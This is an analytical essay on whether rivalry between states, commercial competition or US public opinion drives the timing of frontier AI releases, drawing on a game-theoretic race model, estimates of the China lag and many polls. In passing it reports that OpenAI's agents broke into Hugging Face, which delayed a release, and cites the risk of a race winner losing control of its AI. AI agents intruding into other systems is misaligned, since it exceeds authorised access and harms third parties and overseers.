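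Both accounts could be true. OpenAI may have had a nearly finished model and released it up to 20 days sooner because of Google. The code red, which moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT from other projects, would then have changed the release date too. The Verge relied on unnamed sources, though. Its report, copied on the site techyes, adds that development problems and shortages of server capacity also shift OpenAI's dates.

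The releases of September 2026 were even closer together. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Google and Meta also released models, and The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) counts four developers in 72 hours. Hospodářské noviny's *OpenAI uvedla GPT-6 Astra a mluví o obecné umělé inteligenci* describes Astra as OpenAI's reaction to Anthropic. OpenAI's launch material compared the two models directly, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra; Claims Lead Over Claude Fable 5.1*. The comparison shows that OpenAI was paying attention to Fable 5.1, but because a company can add a rival's scores to a table in an afternoon, it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 determined when Astra was released.

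Neither company seems to have explained publicly why it chose its release date. But OpenAI said it needed more computing capacity before it could offer Astra widely, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, which relays the Financial Times. So the timing of the general release may have depended on that capacity, even if rivalry affected the timing of the limited release.

OpenAI's earlier delay also makes it hard to see Astra as a response to Fable 5.1. The pause after the Hugging Face break-in held Astra back by some weeks, and without it Astra would probably have come out in August, before Fable 5.1 was released. Anthropic could have hurried to release Fable 5.1 first, since OpenAI had been talking about Astra for weeks, but no other planned date for Fable 5.1 has been reported to compare with the actual one. The government was also involved to some degree, since Washington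 had restricted Anthropic's previous models that summer and OpenAI had told the administration about its plans for Astra.

### Coincidence and foreign competitors

Developers now release so many models that some releases will fall close together by chance. Suppose five developers each independently release an important model every 60 days. The chance that a particular rival releases one within two days of a given launch is 5 in 60. With four rivals, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (55/60)⁴, or about 29%. Releases by four developers within 72 hours are much less likely to be a coincidence, although a shared cause, such as the supply of new chips, could also bunch releases.

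GPT-5.2 is the only one of the three cases with a reported change of plan after a rival moved. That case is fairly good evidence that domestic competition can bring a release forward by days or weeks. GPT-4o fits the same explanation, and the September releases add little evidence.

A foreign company can be a commercial rival too. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. An American company that speeds up its releases because it is losing customers to Moonshot is responding to a Chinese competitor, but it need not be motivated by nationalism. After DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, OpenAI promised to bring forward some releases, which may have been a commercial reaction of this kind. If so, a release that follows a Chinese one is poor evidence of patriotic pressure unless officials or voters also did something that affected the developer.

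Commercial rivalry explains much less of what governments do. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep Fable 5 on sale in June 2026, but it took the model offline after a letter from the Commerce Department. Competitors may lobby for or against such a letter, but officials decide whether to send it, and they don't lose customers when a rival releases first.

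## The view that fear between states is enough

The American government barred non-Americans from using Fable 5, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. People who think fear between states is enough would expect officials to do this whatever voters thought. A government can't be sure what a rival would do with better AI, so it tries to stay ahead and keep its best systems from the rival.

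If two governments would race even without elections, newspapers or lobbyists, public opinion isn't needed to explain the race, though it could still make it worse. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, comes close to such a case because it was secret, so American voters could hardly have demanded it. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) describe how the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some of them worried until after the first test. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

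However, the United States was at war with Germany when it raced to build the atomic bomb, whereas it trades with China. The bomb project shows that fear can be enough to start a race, but it doesn't show that fear explains the AI race.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe, so both arm. Suppose neither of two rival governments wants to attack the other, and one trains a model to find and repair flaws in its own country's software. The same model could find flaws in the rival's banks and power grid. The rival can't tell which use the first government intends, so it trains a similar model. The first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

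Something like this may have happened in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners access to its model Mythos Preview. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic chose the quotation to support its own case, but it shows how a defensive tool can look from abroad.

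Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* adds a reason for governments to fear this kind of attack. If China could erase Americans' bank balances, launching nuclear weapons would be an absurd response, and the United States couldn't hack back if China's better AI also protected Chinese systems.

Governments can count missiles, but AI "escapes easy counting", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and two governments may disagree about who is ahead. Estimates of China's lag vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found a lag of four to six months on tests with published questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Chinese developers may be training their models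 to the published tests, perhaps unintentionally, which could explain the difference.

One test can also give a very different impression from the rest. Zhipu reported that its GLM-5.3 model had scored 84.5% at finding software flaws, slightly more than the 83.8% it gave for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified the results. American officials responsible for preventing surprises might reasonably plan for the smallest estimate of the gap between the two countries' models, and officials in Beijing have the same reason to overestimate what American companies haven't released.

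### A model of a dangerous race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model this situation as a game between two states that compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a fixed research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. The state with the higher performance is more likely to win, and only the winner uses the technology. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.5, there is a 50% chance that the technology works and a 50% chance of a disaster that hurts both states equally.

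A state values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. A state with an enmity of 0.9 therefore values a rival's safe win at only 0.1.

The results also depend on decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small advantage in performance wins the race. At low decisiveness, the weaker state may get lucky. At the extreme, the better performer always wins, and the paper gives a simple formula for what happens if both states know each other's capabilities. The leader's safety is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The laggard's safety is the leader's multiplied by 1 minus enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, this gives:

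| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0% |

When the gap is 0.45, the leader can keep 0.45 more safety than the laggard and still match its performance. The laggard won't cut its safety below 0.05, because winning at that level is worth 0.05, the same as it expects if the leader wins (0.1 × 0.5). When the gap is only 0.09, the leader has to give up nearly all its safety to stay in front.

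The states in this calculation race even though it includes no voters. But voters could affect how much a government minds losing. With a gap of 0.45, the chance of disaster would be 10% if enmity were 0.5, and 50% if an angry public raised enmity to 0.9. So even if fear between states is enough to start a race, public opinion could have a large effect on how much safety each side gives up.

Learning a rival's strength can make the race safer or more dangerous. Two states that discover they are far apart have less reason to cut corners on safety, because the laggard probably can't catch up and the leader doesn't need to hurry. If they discover they are close, both have a strong reason to do so. When capabilities are secret, a state bases its choice on its own strength, so one that knows it is weak takes more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is more dangerous than secrecy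 only when decisiveness is high. When decisiveness is lower, the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one.

A state that wrongly thinks it is behind may speed up, as the United States did in the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons so secretly that it didn't set off a race with its rivals.

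Because AI companies publish test scores and sell their models, AI is closer to the open case than a secret weapons programme is. When a Chinese company releases a strong model, Washington can see that the race is close. Whether this is dangerous depends on decisiveness, which nobody knows for AI. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" once AI can improve itself. In the early years of atomic research, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published their results. The United States increased its spending drastically as the estimates narrowed. By the same logic, governments would compete harder over AI once they became confident that extra effort would bring victory.

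The model treats capability as fixed, so it can't be used to judge whether a country should try to widen its lead. It also leaves out the possibility that the attempt would provoke the other side to try harder.

### The strategic case for a lead

Anthropic argues in its May 2026 paper that democracies should try to widen their lead over China in AI. It mainly fears that AI would let authoritarian rulers carry out surveillance and repression without human enforcers. It also expects governments to be able to use a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. That would give democracies time to set rules for the technology before China had anything comparable.

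Anthropic says that companies in a close race would "feel more pressure to release new models and products faster", with less testing beforehand. Governments might also hesitate to regulate. This resembles the result in the table, where a wide gap is safer than a narrow one. On this account, a one-year lead would give the leader room to be cautious. Noahpinion also expects China to be more willing to cooperate on safety if American systems are comfortably ahead.

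Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, but a more serious difficulty is how decisive it thinks a lead would be. It rejects the word "race" because there may be no finish line, only a continuing contest for advantage. Yet it also thinks 2026 may turn out to have been America's "breakaway opportunity". A few months of caution should be recoverable if the contest has no end, but they would matter much more if the leader could break away for good.

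Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung reply to the general case for racing in the October 2026 version of *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They identify three dangers. The United States might lose the race it started. A rival that feared permanent defeat might start a war first, though attacking a nuclear power to stop its AI research seems hard to imagine now. And the winner might lose control of the system it built.

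Rendall and his co-authors also doubt that a country well ahead would "cash in" some of its lead to make superintelligence safe, as Aschenbrenner had argued it could. This requires a government that wants to slow down at the critical moment, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether such a system would be under control. An American monopoly could also give a would-be dictator at home the powers that Aschenbrenner feared Beijing would gain.

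That is probably their best objection to Anthropic's case too, since a lead allows caution but doesn't ensure it. OpenAI did give up some weeks over Astra, but only after its agents had broken into another company. The reply is less persuasive about AI short of superintelligence. A government could reasonably worry about a rival's cyberattacks and surveillance even if it expected no system to take over the world. Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether China is more likely to cooperate or to race when it is well behind.

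Rendall and his co-authors see little sign yet of a full race between states. They don't find the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Washington's looser rules on chip sales to China don't suggest that it is consistently trying to win. But even a call for restraint can look hostile. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down, but also for tighter chip controls on China. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) reported that Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert, called the slowdown talk a way to pressure China. Sputnik and the Global Times, where his remarks first appeared, are Russian and Chinese state media, so this isn't good evidence of what China's leaders privately believe. It does show how easily a proposal that combines restraint with export controls can look like an attempt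 to preserve a lead.

### A warning from a departing official

If officials fear China for reasons other than winning votes, they should still fear it when they no longer need votes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, called Axios in January 2025 with three days left in the job and warned that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe, and whether China or America prevailed.

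Biden's party had already lost the election, so Sullivan had little to gain from voters by saying this. The public doesn't seem to have been pressing him either. Shortly afterwards, the Atlantic Council, a think tank, published a commentary saying that the interview hadn't received the attention it deserved. The same month, DeepSeek's R1 surprised people who had thought China was much further behind. In a later interview with PBS, Sullivan contrasted their surprise with the view inside the government.

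But a telephone interview with a news outlet is public. Sullivan was addressing the incoming administration, and he may have wanted to influence other officials and the public. The interview also doesn't show whether he formed his view from intelligence briefings, from talking to AI companies, from years of hearing politicians describe China as a rival, or in some other way. Records of officials' private conversations would be much better evidence, especially if the officials rejected a delay because of China and never mentioned voters. Even those records wouldn't rule out that voters influenced members of Congress or the next president.

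Fear of China also didn't lead Sullivan to recommend speed regardless of the risks. In January 2026 he argued that neither country should race ahead without discussing the risks with the other (Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). He pointed to a November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

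### What a delay would cost

A government that fears a rival still has to judge how much of its lead a delay would use up. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "really, every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*). His conclusion assumes that Chinese developers would keep moving at the same speed if American ones slowed down.

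The newsletter ChinaTalk challenged this assumption in December 2026. It estimated that China was six to seven months behind the United States but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. It calls this practice "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers can copy methods that Americans have proved, buy training data more cheaply a few months later, and learn from published research or stolen secrets.

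They can also use distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers to questions. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's best model. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

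ChinaTalk's estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute found that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk estimates that the total benefit of drafting is somewhat larger.

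If these figures are roughly right, holding back a release might reduce the American lead very little. Suppose American companies now release each model as soon as it is ready, with China 6.5 months behind, and then start holding every model for six months. The effect on that lead depends on how much progress Chinese developers lose without new models to copy.

| Progress China loses during a six-month hold | Gap between the best models built | Gap between the best models released |
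|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| None | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |

The first row is close to ChinaTalk's own example. China would fall further behind the systems inside American companies, while the gap on the open market would stay the same. Even in the last row, the American government could have access to a model 6.5 months ahead of anything in China. ChinaTalk notes that a release delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. It would give testers more time, but it wouldn't reduce the danger from models that companies use internally.

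Limits on training would shrink the American lead more. ChinaTalk expects a cap on computing power to erase some of it but probably not all, because each step forward in AI takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives American companies a 13-month lead, and each doubling adds the same amount of time, halving their computing power would shorten that lead by a little over three months.

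The evidence for all of this is thin. ChinaTalk concedes that data on distillation are scarce and that other estimates vary. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to block distillation. Anthropic says early results suggest its measures have cut the data that Chinese companies collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the measures last, they may already provide much of the benefit of delaying a release. A delay would also lose American companies some revenue, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

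Chinese developers might also adapt. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news report in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that copying could narrow the gap with competitors but would make it hard to overtake them. If other developers followed him, a delay that cut off their supply of American models might push them towards more original research. The United States could then lose more of its lead in the long run than the table allows for.

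Better estimates may not settle how long the United States can safely delay. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. When the researcher Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer (Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). She found that the implicit answer in American policy was that larger is always better. She blames this partly on weak evidence. For example, people cite China's total electricity supply as proof that China is catching up, even when tests of its models show otherwise.

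The difference between the two gaps in the table could make this anxiety worse. Officials can ask a company about its unreleased models, but voters and most politicians see only the released ones. In the last row, a six-month hold would leave the real lead unchanged but make China appear to have almost caught up. A president who ordered the hold would have to ask the public to believe in a lead they couldn't see.

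## What people say when asked about an AI race

Few Americans think the United States leads China in AI, but a president who held back an American model would need voters to trust that it does. In June 2026, 36% of Americans told Pew Research Center that China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, and only 12% said the reverse. Another 18% called the two countries equal, and a third weren't sure. If voters punish leaders for falling behind, Americans should be demanding faster progress on AI.

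Pollsters mostly don't ask people about an AI race directly. Most people want their country to lead in AI, but very few want AI to develop faster. Either finding can make a headline, because polls have asked different questions and people tend to quote the answers as if they were interchangeable. It helps to separate four questions: whether leading is important, whether AI is moving too fast, whether people would slow down if it meant falling behind, and whether the issue decides their vote.

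### Wanting to lead

Pew Research Center asked Americans how important it is for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". In its *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22% said extremely important, 21% very, 34% somewhat, 13% not too and 9% not at all. A journalist could accurately report either that 77% of Americans think leadership is at least somewhat important or that only 22% think it is extremely important.

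RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) sounds much more emphatic. In the spring of 2025, the research institute asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of U.S. leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Of those surveyed, 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or higher. RAND concluded that the public's answer to whether AI is a must-win contest was "a resounding yes".

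But the 72% includes everyone who answered even slightly above the midpoint, so it is more comparable to Pew's 77% than to Pew's 43%. The two surveys may have found similar opinions. RAND also asked about leadership in the "development and use" of AI, and a country can lead in using AI without releasing models sooner.

Leading in AI looks less urgent when people rate it alongside other aims. In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, asked adults what the government should prioritise in AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with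 China, which ranked last of the six aims in the article, behind the economy and the environment too.

### Wanting to slow down

The same AP-NORC poll found that 64% of adults think AI in the United States is developing too quickly, 8% think it is developing too slowly, and about a quarter are content with the pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Pew survey seven months earlier, 63% said "too quickly", 19% said the pace was about right, and 2% said "too slowly" (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). Another 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion, which may account for some of the difference between 2% and 8%.

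In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% said AI was moving "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). These figures are too close together, and come from too many pollsters, to show a trend. Still, AP-NORC's figure in September was hardly higher than Pew's in February, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in between.

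In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. People sometimes confuse this finding with the results above, but it doesn't show whether respondents liked the pace, since people who are surprised by it may still welcome it.

People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting a developer to delay a model. A parent may mean that schools are adopting chatbots too quickly, and a truck driver may be thinking of self-driving trucks. Neither necessarily has an opinion about whether OpenAI should release a model in September or October.

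CBS News (2025) came closer to asking about political demand when it asked in December 2025 whether the Trump administration was focusing too much, too little or about the right amount on promoting AI development. Only 12% said too little, against 45% who said too much. That 12% is probably the most direct measure of unmet demand for a race. But some of the 43% who said "about right" may have wanted a race and believed one was already under way. Some of those who said "too much" may have wanted the government to work on something else, since 73% said it was doing too little about prices.

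### When slowing down has a price

People can easily say that AI is moving too fast when they don't have to give anything up. Several pollsters have therefore asked people to weigh caution against competition with other countries.

A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked voters whether they preferred a careful approach to developing AI, to manage the risks, or rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose the careful approach. But "careful" is an attractive word, and voters could choose it without accepting that China would win.

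In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked registered voters whether they would want stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially ceding the American lead to China. A majority preferred the rules, according to Swartz (2026) in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Swartz, who works for the firm, doesn't give percentages, so the majority could be narrow or large.

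AIPI, an advocacy group that favours regulation, polled likely voters in June 2026 for its *AI Toplines* (2026). It told them that some leaders wanted to help American companies innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors, while some officials worried about national security risks from models released without review. Asked which approach they preferred, 69% wanted the government to focus more on safety review and 19% on helping companies develop AI quickly. AIPI's description of safety review listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, but its description of the alternative listed no comparable dangers if China pulled ahead.

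The table includes the polls already described, plus CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) poll and two NBC News polls about data centres from the midterm campaign.

| Question | Poll and date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it important to lead? | RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | 37% gave it 10 out of 10; 72% gave it 6 or more |
| | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | 43% said extremely or very important |
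| | CBS News, September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Most said the US must develop AI faster than China |
| | AP-NORC, September 2026, in the Los Angeles Times | 2,140 adults | About half or slightly fewer called competing with China highly important |
| Is AI moving too fast? | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Adults | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
| | Economist/YouGov, May 2026, in Tech Newsday | Adults | 71% too fast |
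| | AP-NORC, September 2026, in Labow | 2,140 adults | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Would you slow down if it meant falling behind? | Change Research, March 2025, in Swartz | 2,299 registered voters | A majority wanted stricter rules even if US companies became less competitive |
| | Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | About 80% for a careful approach, 20% for rapid advancement |
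| | Change Research, April 2026, in Swartz | 2,702 registered voters | A majority wanted stricter rules even at the risk of ceding the lead |
| | AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 69% for safety review, 19% for speed |
| Does the issue decide your vote? | NBC News, October 2026 | Voters | 3% named AI data centres as the top issue |
| | NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | Voters | 56% called data centres a crucial or major factor |

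The share of people who want more speed ranges from 2% to about 20%. It is lowest in the polls that asked only about the pace of AI and highest in those that gave a reason for speed, such as staying ahead of China. This suggests that framing AI as a race persuades some people to favor speed. But the Fox and AIPI polls also offered no answer like "about right", so some people who were content with the current pace may have chosen speed instead.

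The evidence on votes is the weakest, because both NBC results concern data centres, which people can oppose without caring whether China or the United States builds the better model.

### How wording changes the answer

TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) shows how a pollster can make the public sound alarmed about China. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, wants one national set of AI rules to replace state laws. In November 2025 it asked registered voters how concerning it was that adversaries like China "could be winning the race on artificial intelligence". TechNet reports in its summary that 69% would be concerned, but only 33% were very concerned, and respondents did not have to choose between this worry and any other. The question also presupposes that there is a race and that China is an adversary.

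The TechNet and Pew polls produced opposite results on who is ahead. In TechNet's, 48% of voters said the United States was leading the race in developing and implementing AI, and 25% said China. In Pew's, three times as many people said China was ahead as said the United States was. Pew asked people to compare the two countries and let them answer that the two were equal, whereas TechNet asked which country in the world was leading. TechNet also surveyed registered voters, while Pew surveyed adults in general, and the surveys were seven months apart. It is hard to say how much each difference contributed, but anyone who claims that Americans think they are losing, or winning, can cite a poll of nearly 2,000 people or more.

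AIPI's poll is the most useful for studying wording, because the same 1,007 people answered all the questions within two days. When AIPI asked which of two goals they put first in AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving AI developers the freedom to innovate. A voter could choose strategic advantage because she wants tighter control over AI companies, so the 71% doesn't necessarily show support for a race.

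Support for a ban on stronger AI varied even more. AIPI asked voters about temporarily making it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no AI regulation, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. Campaigners and companies could therefore each cite an accurate figure that supported their side.

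The same thing happened with data centres. When the alternative was unregulated data centres, 57% of respondents chose a ban on new ones in their community, but 38% did when the alternative was data centres with safeguards on the AI itself. Many people seem to choose a ban mainly to reject an industry without rules. Polls that offer only two extremes can therefore overstate how many voters want to stop AI, just as TechNet's can overstate how many are afraid of losing to China.

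Changing the alternatives moved support for the ban AIPI asked about by 42 points, far more than the sampling error in either poll. The margin of error is 2.9 points for the AP-NORC poll, which uses a panel recruited by random selection, and 4.2 points for AIPI's, which uses web panels.

### Whether the two answers conflict

In AIPI's figures, 71% put strategic advantage first and 69% prefer safety review to speed. If both figures come from the same sample, at least 40% of respondents (71 + 69 − 100) gave both answers, so the results can't be explained entirely by some Americans wanting to lead and others wanting to slow down.

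Most respondents to the September 2026 CBS News poll similarly said that the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and also wanted AI development to slow down. Very few wanted to stop it altogether.

These views are compatible if the United States has a big enough lead, if China slows down too, or if a country can stay ahead by holding its rivals back. In AIPI's poll, 64% supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. Such export controls can satisfy someone who wants to beat China without requiring any American company to release a model sooner.

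Support for leading and support for caution conflict only if caution means losing the lead, which is the case Change Research asked about. In March 2025, the voters it polled wanted to preserve the American lead and slow China's progress. When they had to choose between the lead and stricter rules, most chose stricter rules. So they probably did want the United States to lead, but less than they wanted safety.

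Even this choice was fairly abstract. Respondents could have taken "stricter rules" to mean a label on AI-generated pictures, and "potentially ceding the lead" to mean falling a month behind or losing a war. A politician deciding whether to ask for a six-month delay would want to know how many voters would accept that delay, and how they would react if a Chinese model took first place during it.

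AIPI's question about international safety standards included a more specific objection, that such agreements could slow American progress while adversaries like China carried on without restrictions. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed. A bill to require safety tests before release got 71% support, but AIPI's argument against it didn't mention China. The lower support for international standards may partly reflect fear of China, though some people presumably dislike international agreements anyway.

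### Republicans and Democrats

Republicans care more than Democrats about American leadership in AI. In Pew's June survey, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners called it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. AP-NORC found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too quickly (76% compared with 54%).

Republicans are at 54% on both questions, so the voters most likely to reward Trump for winning an AI race aren't clearly asking him to go faster. Fox News also found that majorities in every group it reports favored a careful approach, although Republicans were more willing than Democrats to forge ahead.

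The party gap almost disappeared when AIPI asked about America's enemies. In its poll, 77% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans put strategic advantage ahead of freedom for developers. Democrats may be less enthusiastic about being the "world's leader" because that sounds like Trump's slogan, while keeping technology from adversaries was also Joe Biden's policy. Or they may have liked the alternative in AIPI's question less, since it favoured AI companies.

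Zaller's account of elite cues implies that the wish to lead should be common in both parties, which doesn't fit well with the 20-point gap in Pew's survey. He would also expect attentive people to want it most, and the evidence on that is mixed. RAND found that people who knew more about AI applications cared more about American leadership, even with controls for sex, education and age. But they weren't noticeably more worried about China taking the lead, and RAND inferred that this worry comes from broader attitudes to China. Knowing about chatbots is a poor measure of how closely someone follows politics, so neither result tests Zaller's theory directly.

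AIPI's poll suggests that Republicans may respond to cues from Trump's administration. When AIPI said that the federal government was already working with companies to test models, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported the testing. When it said that White House officials were considering an order on safety review, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats approved. But when AIPI simply asked people to choose between voluntary and required review, 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose required review.

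The sample included only about 350 people from each party, so these gaps are uncertain, and the mandatory testing bill, which AIPI attributed to Congress, had 72% support in both parties. Still, if the pattern is real, Republican voters would give Trump considerable freedom to slow developers down, because many would approve of a review if it came from his White House.

Large groups that are more likely to think China is ahead don't seem keener for the United States to lead. In Pew's survey, 43% of Democrats thought China was more advanced, against 30% of Republicans. Women were also more likely than men to think so, by 41% to 31%, yet only 36% of women considered American leadership highly important, compared with 50% of men. If voters demanded speed when they thought they were falling behind, one would expect the opposite. These are group averages, however, and Democrats who think China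 is ahead may care more about leading than other Democrats do.

Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 and over considered leadership in AI highly important, but only 26% of those under 30 did. Older Americans vote at higher rates, so voters probably care more about leading than Pew's figure of 43% for all adults suggests.

### Zhang and Dafoe's arms-race experiment

Polls can show that people who hear about China give different answers, but they can't easily show whether an argument about China changed anyone's mind. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this with a randomised experiment, published in 2019. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report, all respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for purposes such as autonomous weapons and surveillance.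 Some respondents then read one of three short news articles:

- The nationalist article said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The risk article said an arms race could increase the danger of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

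Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

People weakly agreed with both statements, and the articles barely changed their answers, except that the risk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist article did not produce a similar increase. This is some evidence against the view that companies and officials create the demand to race, since an official's direct appeal to stay ahead of China barely changed opinion.

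But the experiment can't show the effect of framing AI development as a race, because everyone had already read about an arms race, including the people who saw no article. Anyone likely to respond to the idea of a contest with China may have done so before reading the nationalist article. A better test would have included a group that saw no mention of a race.

Musk's warning about war had an effect and Hawking's didn't, which is also odd. People may have trusted Musk more on this subject, or the appeal to humanity may have distracted from the danger. The result could also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%. Musk now runs an AI developer, so a warning from him might not work the same way today.

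The most lasting result may be that Americans saw little conflict between military investment and cooperation. The correlation between agreeing with one statement and agreeing with the other was −0.05, close to zero, whereas it would have been strongly negative if people had seen the two policies as opposites. People who had read the risk article were more likely to treat them as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning about an arms race has to explain the trade-off, because people don't see it on their own. Years later, the CBS respondents who wanted both to outpace China and to slow down apparently didn't see a trade-off either.

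TechNet's poll is a rougher test of persuasion, with no comparison group. At first, 71% of the voters surveyed preferred a single national AI policy to 50 state policies. They then answered about a dozen more questions, most of which included arguments for a national standard, and several of these mentioned China or other adversaries. When TechNet asked again, 75% preferred the national policy. That is a small gain after so much one-sided argument, though support was already high.

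### Strength of feeling and a visible defeat

An opinion's salience depends partly on how strongly people hold it. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 17% of Americans called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The strongest feelings about AI itself are therefore mostly hostile. But we can't tell from these answers how many people would vote against a president for losing the AI race to China, or for releasing a dangerous model.

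It is also not obvious how people would express such a feeling at an election. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job with it. Only 23% trusted the Democrats more, and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Someone who badly wants AI to slow down may not know which party to vote for, so even a strong preference can put little pressure on either one.

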